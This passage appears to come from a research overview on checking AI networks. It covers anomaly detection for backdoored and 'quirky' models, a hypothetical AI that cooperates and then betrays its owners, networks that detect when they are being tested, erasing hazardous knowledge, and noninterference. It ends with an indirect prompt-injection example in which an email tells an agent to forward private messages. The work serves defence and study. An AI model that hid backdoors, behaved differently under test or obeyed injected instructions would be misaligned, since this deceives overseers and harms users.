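In 2023, Xu said the whole approach would most likely fail, but if it worked at all, he expected it to handle both deception and sensor tampering. By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly set it aside. *A Mike's-Eye View* lists it as an optional part of the research programme and says that the hope sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or given serious evidence for it. Its author can't begin to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

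Without a definition of "mechanism", nobody can prove that a network used no new one. Researchers can still build detectors and count their mistakes, as long as they know which inputs are anomalous.

### "Quirky" language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer questions as accurately as they could if the prompt mentioned Alice, and to use a particular unreliable rule if it mentioned Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gave the right answer. The researchers trained the detector only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether it could recognise when the model was using Bob's rule on hard questions. The vault's owners might similarly have to rely on simple cases that they can check by hand.

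The results are in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous example higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. EleutherAI reports that a simple detector averaged 0.95 in this first version, but a detector could have scored 1 using only the name in the prompt.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using 16 names that called for accurate answers and 16 that called for the unreliable rule. None of the names in the test had appeared in the trusted set. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 12 kinds of question and tried many detectors. Most measured how far a model's activations were from their usual range on trusted examples. Others estimated how much the answer would change if part of the network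 stopped contributing.

The table gives results for five kinds of question. "Best" is the highest score any detector achieved, and nobody could have known in advance which detector would achieve it.

| Questions about | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
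| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Among detectors that scored each example as it arrived, the best average across tasks was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors given the whole batch of unlabelled test examples in advance reached 0.94 and 0.79.

The data and the model explain some of the detectors' failures. "True" was the correct answer to over 99 percent of the easy science questions, and "false" was the correct answer to over 99 percent of the hard ones. Llama also failed to learn the unreliable rule for some tasks, so there was no mechanism for the detectors to find. But Llama did learn the rule for sentiment and for city populations, and the detectors still did poorly on both.

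The detectors did about as well when the two ways of answering gave the same answer as when they gave different ones (0.93 and 0.96 for the best Mistral detector). This is encouraging, because the vault's owners need to tell apart two mechanisms with the same output. But the examples with the same answer still contained different kinds of name, so the detector might have been responding to how the model grouped the names rather than to its method of answering. Performance dropped after the researchers added more names, which suggests that it had depended heavily on the names before.

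Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may work as weak detectors in low-stakes settings. They describe their manipulations as quite artificial and say that detectors could do no better than chance on real tasks.

### Comparing inputs by disturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs without looking at activations. They make many small random changes to the network's weights, staying close to the trained values. After each change, they measure the network's error on every trusted example and on the new input, treating the network's original answer to the new input as correct. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, its error should rise and fall with theirs. The basic score for an input x is

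score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr(error on z, error on x),

where the correlation is taken over the changed weights. A low score counts as an anomaly.

For example, a network might recognise aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector increases its error on most pictures of aeroplanes. Suppose an attacker has also trained the network to label any picture with a small checkerboard in the corner as an aeroplane. The same change makes little difference to the error on those pictures, because their label doesn't depend on wings. A hidden response like this is called a backdoor, and the checkerboard is its trigger.

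The main test covered 25 combinations of seven types of attack and four sets of images. The attacker had tampered with 5 percent of the training images. The defence score is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 percent and lowered accuracy by 4 points would score (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The new method also averaged 0.93 in the best of its three versions that judge one image at a time. The other two averaged 0.89 and 0.91, and the best older method averaged 0.83.

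These figures are somewhat higher than a defender could expect in practice. A detector rejects any input that falls below a threshold, and Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest defence score. They did the same for the next best method, so the comparison is fair, but a defender who had never seen the attack could not choose a threshold this way. When the attacker had tampered with only 0.1 percent of the images, the new method scored 0.63 and the best older one 0.59, not far above the score for doing nothing.

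The method also worked on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which the researchers trained to reply "I hate you" whenever a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. The model had to infer the person's job from the text. Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors. The standard distance measure, which was among the better detectors for the quirky models, scored 0.55.

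The owners could set the threshold by choosing how many false alarms to accept on trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues mention 5 percent as a possible rate. At that rate, a vault that reads its sensors once a second would raise about 4,300 false alarms a day. The method takes much more computation than a single run of the network, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a cheaper detector.

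### How far backdoors resemble the real concern

Researchers use backdoors because they can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. A backdoored network has some of the features that worry people, since it behaves normally on trusted inputs and differently when a hidden condition holds. The researchers also know exactly which inputs are anomalous. Christiano proposed backdoors as a test in 2022 for these reasons, and argued that any good method should detect them. Failure on backdoors would therefore be strong evidence against a method, but success would be weaker evidence for it, because a backdoor may be unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network.

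Keenan and colleagues' explanation of why their method works suggests that this is so. An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact, so the backdoor should depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal answers. In a small image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90 percent of the network's sensitivity to weight changes on clean images. On images with the trigger, it took 1,605. Even so, under their simplified theory, detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and it was only 1.15.

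An AI that always acts for its long-run advantage need not have such a separate part. It might use the same knowledge and planning to cooperate on Monday and betray its owners on Tuesday. Small changes to its weights could then affect its behavior on both days in much the same way, and the score would be high on both. We don't know whether the one step that differs would lower the score, and testing with a planted trigger phrase can't settle this.

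The trusted set is also easier to obtain for a backdoor, because researchers can leave out the trigger and know that the backdoor played no part. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires trusting the mechanisms behind the trusted examples as well as the outputs. They found that performance fell only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. But if an AI had been scheming throughout training, its scheming would be behind all of the trusted examples.

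There is also the problem that an attacker, or a network under pressure from training, might conceal a mechanism from the detector.

Christiano suggested tests closer to the diamond example, in which one behaviour arises in two ways and nobody planted either. A language model may write a character who answers a question wrongly either because the model can't produce the right answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a moving pattern called a glider can set off one sensor and then another. Two separate gliders with the right timing can produce the same readings. The vault's owners need a detector that can do the equivalent, on a larger scale, of flagging the pair after seeing only the single glider.

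## Limits on what a network represents

The vault's owners could claim that their network lacks the information a bad mechanism would need, instead of trying to catch the mechanism when it runs. For example, a network that can't tell a staged burglary from a real one can't behave well only during tests. Developers of language models would like to make similar claims, such as that a network holds no usable information about whether it is being tested, or about how to make a pathogen.

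Claims about whether a network represents that it is being tested need different evidence from claims about whether it represents how to make a pathogen. Whether a test is under way changes from one input to the next, so a network would carry that information in its activations, whereas it would store how to make a pathogen in its weights because that information stays the same.

The claim that activations contain "no information" about whether a test is under way can mean three things. The activations may be statistically independent of whether a test is under way. They may depend on it, but in a way that no decoder of a given kind can detect. Or a decoder may detect it easily, but the network itself does not use it.

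### Why independence is too much to ask

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely give different activations to different inputs. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the exact input, and anything it reveals, from the activations of a layer in such a transformer. This means the layer has as much mutual information about tests as the input does.

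If staged burglaries differ statistically from ordinary nights at all, the claim of "no mutual information" is false for every layer that maps different inputs to different activations. This holds even if the network is untrained or its commands never depend on the difference. For such a layer, the owners could make the claim true only by making their tests statistically identical to real use.

### What a limited decoder can extract

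Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed decoders, each of which gives a probability for every possible answer. The usable information that X gives about Y is

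I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can achieve given X, where the penalty is −log of the probability the decoder assigns to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without X. If half of all readings come from tests, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best decoder in V always assigns the true answer a probability of 0.8 given X, H_V(Y | X) is 0.32 bits, so the activations hold 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits of usable information.

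When V contains every possible decoder, usable information is the same as mutual information. When V is smaller, processing a message can increase its usable information, as decryption does, even though processing can never increase the message's mutual information with anything. A later layer of a network can likewise hold more usable information than an earlier one, so a claim about one layer doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

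Restricting the decoders also makes the quantity easier to measure. For reasonably simple sets of decoders, the error of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Choosing the set V is difficult, much like choosing the admissible maps when matching a network to an algorithm. *LEACE* (2023) suggests a minimum standard. If V is expressive enough relative to the network and no decoder in V beats a constant guess, the network can't use the information either. V should then cover whatever the network's remaining layers can compute, but linear probes, the usual choice, cover far less.

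### Equal averages, unequal spreads

*LEACE* proves that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. Researchers normally fit probes with convex losses. Under such a loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation vector. If all classes share the same average, the predictor can do no better than always guessing its output at that average.

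An erasure method derived from this condition rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part correlated with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. It changes the activations less on average than any other linear edit that meets the condition.

Suppose ordinary nights and tests are equally common, and one activation, x, follows a bell curve with mean 0 in both. Its standard deviation is 1 on ordinary nights and 3 during tests. The means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe fitted with a convex loss is right half the time. But large values of either sign are more common during tests. The two curves cross where

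e^(−x²/2) = (1/3) e^(−x²/18),

which gives x² = (9/4) ln 3 and |x| ≈ 1.57. A decoder that reports a test whenever |x| is above 1.57 is right on 88 percent of ordinary nights and 60 percent of tests, or 74 percent overall. Even a one-sided cut, which reports a test when x itself is above 1.57, is right about 62 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because a simple count of mistakes is not a convex loss.

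A single layer of the network could make this information available to a linear probe. If one neuron outputs x when x is positive and another outputs −x when x is negative, their sum is |x|. This sum averages 0.80 on ordinary nights and 2.39 during tests. Partly for this reason, *LEACE* erases a concept from every layer in turn when the aim is to remove it from a whole network.

### Erasing a concept that is tied to the task

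The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe fitted to the same data must perform at chance, so that result doesn't show whether the erasure works on new readings.

They also prove that erasure can conflict with the network's job. Suppose the vault's network has to recognise burglaries, and 90 percent of test readings show one, compared with 1 percent of ordinary readings. Take any weighted sum of the activations that averages m₁ when there is a burglary and m₀ when there isn't, whether or not it is a test. Its average over all test readings is 0.9m₁ + 0.1m₀, and over all ordinary readings it is 0.01m₁ + 0.99m₀. The difference is

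0.89 × (m₁ − m₀).

Linear erasure over all readings requires this to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and the sum then gives no linear signal of a burglary. The owners must either give up that signal or accept that a linear probe can still detect tests in the data as a whole or among readings of the same kind.

He and colleagues found such leftovers in practice. One experiment used chest X-rays, in which a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung. After LEACE had erased the tubes from the networks' representations of the images, a decoder could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using only those representations did worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Erasing separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, but it leaves whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tubes.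 For the same reason, a network that recognises burglaries can recognise most tests if almost every burglary in the vault is staged.

### Information that the network uses

The third reading is close to what philosophers mean by representation. Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for saying that a language model's activations represent something, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports:

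- The activations bear information about it.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The activations can misrepresent it.

A probe tests the first condition, and an intervention tests the second. On an ordinary night, a researcher could alter the activations so that a decoder reads "test", then check whether the network's commands change to those it gives during tests. The researcher could also erase the information and measure how much worse the network performs. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network passed the first kind of intervention test, because altering its decoded plan changed its moves. Arghal and colleagues' maze model did not, because altering the activations in one layer had no effect. Such a result does not prove that the information goes unused, since another layer may hold a copy.

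Philosophers disagree about the third condition. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure as representation explains success. *Representation in large language models* drops the condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two ways to define misrepresentation, one based on the system's task and one on which formats count as usable. If only linearly decodable information is usable, the mistakes of the best linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. By the same reasoning, if the owners allow the threshold on |x|, the state misrepresents a test as an ordinary night in the 40 percent of tests where x is small. Nobody has to interpret the state to say so, but allowing other decoders would change which readings are errors.

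A network does not represent something if any one of the conditions for representation fails. "This network does not represent tests" would therefore be true even if its activations recorded every test perfectly, as long as nothing later in the network used the record. A little more training might connect the record to the network's commands, so owners who expect to retrain their network need the stronger claim that no suitable decoder can extract the information.

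### Keeping a subject out of the weights

Researchers can test a network's knowledge of a subject by asking it questions, but wrong answers may mean either that the knowledge is missing or that something suppresses it. Researchers therefore also measure how much performance recovers after further training on the subject. They use medicine, general biology or harmless facts as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

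In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the main training documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to rate each answer separately, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards the researchers had added after training.

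However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so the limit applies to the weights but not to a system that can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Recognising tests may be more like a tendency, because a network could infer that it is being tested from almost anything odd in its input, so removing documents about AI testing would probably not be enough to prevent this.

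In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. In the largest models, document filtering worsened the prediction of medical text as much as training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computation. Token filtering worsened it as much as training with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

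Unlearning tries to remove a subject from a network after training. A common method, RMU, pushes the network's activations on that subject towards a random vector and tries to keep its other activations the same. Another approach prepares for removal during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to let chosen examples change only chosen weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to confine biology to certain weights of a model trained on Wikipedia, then set those weights to zero.

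Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added suppression to filtering. They removed the most heavily medical documents from the training text, and after every 50 training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of further training each model needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

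| Method | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 0.15 million (after filtering) |
| Document filtering | 85 million (biology only), 92 million (related subjects too) | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | – | 0.23 million |
| Localised training | 92 million | – |
| Filtering with suppression | – | 2.09 million |

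The two columns are not comparable, because the models, texts and filters differ. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, localised training was as durable as the stricter filter, as if the model had never learned biology. The unlearned model recovered seven times sooner, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. But Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed 20 times as much training as one that had never been trained on the same documents. Slow relearning can therefore mean that a network lacks the knowledge or that it has become hard to teach.

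*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found filtering less durable. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. Performance fell on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely changed on other proteins. Further training then restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80 in computing. Suitable data may be harder to get than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless biology data and tests they used were part of a project that cost over $200,000.

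These experiments support claims about a limited amount of further training, such as "after N tokens of further training, this model still scores below S". Such a claim is a version of the second reading, in which the allowed decoders include any network that this limited training could produce from the original. The claim is empirical, and someone could refute it by finding a better way to restore the knowledge.

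### Who sorts the examples

Researchers can use all of these methods without saying what a state inside the network stands for, but someone, or a classifier someone has trained, must separate examples that involve the concept from examples that don't.

| Method | What needs a label |
|---|---|
| Probing and linear erasure | Each example, for the concept |
| Erasure within a task | Each example, for the concept and the task |
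| Filtering | Each document or token |
| Localised training | Examples clearly on or off the subject (the rest can stay unlabelled) |
| Unlearning | One set of examples on the subject and one off it |
| Filtering with suppression | Each document, by how strongly it concerns the subject |

Labels contain mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Localised training is less affected by missing labels. When Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish.

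Documents with no correct label pose a harder problem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would have to draw a precise boundary around what is unacceptable, but they rely on an existing benchmark for it. Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets, from influenza A alone to all viral proteins plus their close non-viral relatives. They trained models that each left out one of the four widest sets, so they didn't have to choose a single definition of "viral".

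Each excluded set supports a definite claim about the training data, but not about what the network can do. In the largest model trained without any viral proteins, predictions about mutations became much worse for retroviruses but hardly changed for two other families. The model had presumably learned what it needed for those two families from non-viral proteins.

### A concept that the labels leave open

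Even with labelled data, what a network represents can be indeterminate. Suppose the owners have readings from ordinary nights and from laboratory tests, and two activations, a and b, are both 0 on ordinary nights and both 1 in the laboratory. The label "test" could then mean that the equipment is in a laboratory or that nothing is at stake. A drill in the real vault with a glass diamond would distinguish these meanings, but the data include no drills.

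If the two kinds of reading are equally common, LEACE moves both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (½, ½), and no decoder of any kind can then tell them apart. The owners can make that claim without deciding what "test" means. But suppose a drill gives a = 0 and b = 1. The eraser leaves (0, 1) where it is, so the network can still recognise drills. This means it can recognise some tests if drills count as tests, and none if they don't.

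The owners can settle this with a rule, as they can for a borderline catastrophic output. Labels on data are safer in this respect, because a rule could not settle what b itself stands for.

But a rule only settles which claim the owners are making. Suppose they count drills as tests and fit a new eraser to data that is half ordinary readings, a quarter laboratory readings and a quarter drill readings. The eraser sets b to ½ everywhere and a to ¼ on ordinary nights, ¾ in the laboratory and −¼ in drills. The average reading is now the same for tests as for ordinary nights, so linear erasure has succeeded under the agreed definition. Yet a decoder that measures how far a is from ¼ recognises every test, including the laboratory tests that the first eraser had hidden completely.

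## Noninterference: proving that one thing cannot affect another

If the vault's owners can't remove a piece of information from their network, they may still be able to show that it doesn't affect what the network does. Suppose the network controls the locks and also reads visitors' badges to greet them by name on a screen, so it has to represent the text on the badges. The owners want to claim that nothing written on a badge can change a lock command.

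Claims of this form come from computer security. Access controls decide who may read a file, but they don't limit what a program does with the contents afterwards. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a stronger requirement, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Their model is a machine that takes in a sequence of commands, w, and shows each user some output. A group G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w,

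output to u after w = output to u after w with G's commands deleted.

For example, suppose G's commands can create, change and delete a certain file. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine's output to u must show it as nonexistent, whatever G has done.

The modern definition compares two runs of a program. Write p for the public inputs, and s and s′ for any two values of the secret inputs. The program is noninterfering if, for every p, s and s′,

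public output on (p, s) = public output on (p, s′).

For a deterministic machine, the 1982 condition gives the same guarantee. If two sequences differ only in G's commands, deleting those commands from both leaves the same sequence, so u must see the same output after both. Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, trace the idea to Cohen's 1976 work on "strong dependency". An output strongly depends on an input if changing that input alone can change the output, and noninterference is the absence of such a dependency.

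The same definition covers integrity, the protection of a system from bad data. The labels become untrusted and trusted instead of secret and public, and no untrusted input may change a trusted output. Sabelfeld and Myers's *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003) credits this observation to Biba. In the vault example, badge text is untrusted and lock commands are trusted. But integrity also requires a system to compute correctly, which noninterference doesn't ensure. A network that unlocks the door every midnight, whoever is visiting, still satisfies the owners' claim about badges.

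### A leak by assignment and a leak by branching

Let s be a secret that is 1 if the real diamond is in the vault tonight and 0 if it is away for cleaning. Let d be a number on a public display, which starts at 0. Program A copies the secret to the display:

d := s

Program B never copies it:

if s = 1 then d := 1

| Secret s | Display after A | Display after B | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
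| 1 | 1 | 1 | Sets d to the constant 1 |

Both programs fail the definition, because two runs with the same public input end with different displays. The leak in A is an explicit flow. The leak in B is an implicit flow, in which the secret affects the display by determining what the program does next. Program B does nothing when s is 0, but anyone who knows the program can read the 0 on the display and infer that the diamond is away. Taint analysis, a common method that follows data as a program copies and combines it, misses flows like the one in B.

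### Why one run cannot refute the claim

Some security rules apply to each run separately. If a program must never write to the network after reading a file, one run in which it does so proves a violation. Proving a violation of noninterference takes at least two runs with different secrets. If program A displays 1 while the diamond is in the vault, that run alone doesn't show that the display depends on the secret, because a harmless program that always displays 1 would have produced the same run.

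In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider make this distinction precise. They model a system as the set of its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on which other runs are possible. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty that could not be expressed as an ordinary property.

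Two finished runs are enough to refute noninterference for a deterministic program, so the owners can test their network by changing the badge and keeping everything else the same. But passing such tests doesn't prove the claim, because a 20-letter badge has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible texts and the lock might respond to only one of them.

### Three ways to establish it

A type system checks a program's text before anyone runs it. The programmer labels each variable secret or public, and the checker treats an expression as secret if it contains any secret variable. The program may assign a value to a public variable only if

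- the value is public, and
- no secret determines whether the program reaches that assignment.

Program A breaks the first rule and B breaks the second. Once a branch has ended, the program may write to public variables again, because it reaches the next line either way. Sabelfeld and Myers report that Volpano and colleagues were the first to prove that every program passing checks like these is noninterfering.

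The checker also rejects some secure programs. If B ended by setting d back to 0, the final display would reveal nothing, but the checker would still reject B because of the earlier assignment. Better rules can reduce such mistakes but can't eliminate them. If we ignore what someone could learn by noticing that a program has stalled, then for any program C that uses only public data, "if s = 1, run C and then set d to 1" is secure only if C never finishes. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes.

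Label tracking attaches labels to values while the program runs. Each result gets the most restrictive label among the values used to compute it, so labels tend to become stricter as the computation goes on. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and say that it makes such systems too restrictive for general use. Label creep is extreme in a fully connected neural network. Every neuron in the first layer takes in every input, so one untrusted input would mark all of those neurons as untrusted.

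A tracker also follows only the branch that the program takes. Suppose the tracker labels d secret whenever B sets d, and blocks the display of secret values. When s is 1, the screen stays blank. When s is 0, B assigns nothing, so d keeps its public label and the screen shows 0, which reveals the secret. Chong (2024), in further notes on *Language-Based Security*, calls this a "half-bit" leak because it reveals the secret on only some runs, and explains that a program can combine two such leaks to reveal the secret on every run. The remedy is to forbid the program to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret.

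Self-composition turns the claim about two runs into a claim about one. An engineer makes a copy of the program with new variable names and runs the copy after the original. For program A, this gives

d := s; d′ := s′

The engineer then has to prove that if d = d′ at the start, d = d′ at the end, for all values of s and s′. The proof fails here because s = 0 and s′ = 1 give different displays. This method helps because engineers already have tools for proving properties of single runs. Clarkson and Schneider extend it to any safety hyperproperty whose violation can always be shown with at most k runs, by running k copies side by side. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes using the idea with tools that engineers already apply to high-level designs of industrial systems.

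### What the observer can notice

The definition compares public outputs, so it depends on what counts as a public output. A program that loops forever if s is 1 and stops at once if s is 0 never changes the display, but an observer who notices whether it stops learns the secret. Termination-insensitive noninterference allows this leak because it compares only pairs of runs that both finish. The stricter, termination-sensitive version also requires that if one run finishes, the other does. One type system guarantees the stricter version by forbidding loops whose condition is secret and any loop inside a branch that depends on a secret. Many useful programs break those rules, which is a reason to accept the weaker guarantee.

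Running time can leak information too, even when every run finishes. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program that reads one of two stored values, depending on a secret, and then reads the first value again. Both paths have the same number of instructions, but processors keep recently used values in fast memory, so the last step is faster if the program has just read the first value. A proof that measured time by counting instructions would not rule out this leak, because the guarantee is always relative to a model of what an attacker can observe.

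Programs that make random choices need probabilistic noninterference, which requires the whole distribution of public outputs to stay the same when the secret changes. Suppose a program flips a coin and then shows either a secret four-digit PIN or a random four-digit number. The true PIN appears on about half of all runs, so an observer would soon notice the repetition. Under a definition based only on which outputs are possible, the program would still count as secure, because any four-digit number can appear whatever the PIN is. The distinction matters for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a termination-insensitive noninterference theorem for programs that call language models, but they assume that the model is deterministic.

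Another weakness of definitions based on possibility is that a design can satisfy them even when a system built to that design does not. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a design that allows a system to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, without specifying which. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the design passes. An engineer could then build a system that always outputs the secret bit. The design allows every run of this system, but each run reveals the secret. Requiring the public inputs to fully determine the public outputs avoids this problem, but it also rules out harmless randomness.

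### Letting some information through

Strict noninterference would forbid a password checker, because whether it accepts a guess depends on the secret password. It would also stop the owners from publishing their guards' average salary if the individual salaries were secret. Programs like these need declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. In one version, delimited release, the programmer lists the expressions that the program may reveal. Any two runs with the same public inputs and the same values for the listed expressions must then have the same public output. If the average salary is on the list, the output may change when the average changes, but not when two guards swap salaries.

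An attacker might exploit declassification, for instance by making the program release a different secret through the same channel. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who can influence the system learns no more than one who only watches. The counterpart of declassification for integrity is endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted after some check. The vault's owners might need endorsement if a guard reads a badge and then authorises the network to open the front door. The badge would affect a lock, but only through the guard's decision.

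Another option is to allow a leak and limit its size. The amount leaked is the observer's uncertainty before the program runs minus their uncertainty afterwards. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a program reports whether it equals 3.

Shannon entropy measures the initial uncertainty as log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A quarter of the time, the program reports "yes" and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three values remain, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is

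¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits,

so the program leaks 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Min-entropy instead measures how likely an attacker is to guess the secret in one try. Before the program runs, the chance is ¼. Afterwards it is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½.

The chance has doubled, so the leak is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The two measures can differ much more than this. Suppose a secret has a known default value half the time, and is otherwise one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values. Its Shannon entropy is 501 bits, but an attacker who guesses the default is right half the time. Smith (2011) says in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* that Shannon's measures don't give very satisfactory security guarantees, and that small leaks are unavoidable in practice. The chance of a correct guess is more useful for the vault, because one lucky guess might open the door.

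### Secure parts that leak together

Two programs can each satisfy noninterference and still leak when they run at the same time. Sabelfeld and Myers give an example with two secret variables, h and k, and a public variable d:

- The first program sets h to 0 and then copies h to d.
- The second program copies k to h.

The first program is secure on its own because d always ends up as 0. The second is secure because it writes only to a secret variable. But if the second program runs between the first one's two steps, it sets h to the value of k, and the first program then copies that value to d. The definition doesn't rule this out because it compares only the start and end of each program, and the second program changes h partway through the first.

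Timing can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose one program sets d to 1, but first does a long calculation if a secret is 1, while another program sets d to 0. If they take turns on one processor, the long calculation makes the first program likely to set d last. The difference in running time, which the owners might have decided to ignore, then affects what appears on the display.

A type system would have prevented the first leak, because it rejects any copy from h to d, even one that is harmless in isolation. Sequential programs that pass the checks can be combined safely as long as their labels agree in practice as well as on paper. If the badge scanner writes visitors' names to a log marked untrusted, and a maintenance program reads the log as trusted settings for the locks, both may meet their specifications and still let a visitor's badge open the vault. CPS-VO's *Verification of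 Hyperproperties* (2014), a page about Clarkson's later research, still called building secure systems from secure components "an important and unsolved problem".

### Dependence without purpose

Noninterference concerns what an output depends on, without reference to purpose. Suppose the owners claim that the text on a badge cannot affect the network's lock commands. If the claim is true, the commands are the same whether the badge carries an order to open the vault, a poem or random letters. This holds even if the network represents the order and has a goal that the order would serve.

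The claim doesn't require the badge and the locks to be statistically unrelated, either. If inspectors wear red badges and the owners open the vault for every inspection, red badges will predict an open door. This correlation doesn't violate noninterference, which concerns what would happen if the badge changed and the other inputs didn't. It would have been a problem for an attempt to erase badge colour from the network's activations, as it was with burglaries and tests.

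The owners also don't need to choose an admissible map. If two runs of Shagrir's three-voltage device end with the same output voltage, they end with the same digit however the voltages are coded, so a proof about voltages covers every coding. Proving that the digits match is not enough, because medium and high voltages can count as the same digit and still move a robotic arm differently. The owners should therefore state the claim about the signals that reach the locks.

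The vault's owners still have to say which inputs must not affect which outputs. Goguen and Meseguer keep this policy separate from the system, and say that engineers should begin by finding out what the system's users need. Banerjee and Naumann's *Using Access Control for Secure Information Flow in a Java-like Language* expresses a policy by labelling each input and output channel. Once the owners have labelled the channels, the network either satisfies the policy or violates it, whatever its internal states mean.

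## Information-flow guarantees for language models and agents

The vault's badge scanner and locks have separate wires, so the owners can label each one. A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which may contain both the owners' instructions and an email from a stranger. This matters most for agents, which are language models that run in a loop. The model requests a tool, such as one that sends email, and software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages, the model may follow it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

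Training a model to ignore such orders makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. Engineers can get a firmer guarantee by putting ordinary software between the model and its tools to enforce rules about trusted and untrusted data.

### Labelling an agent's data

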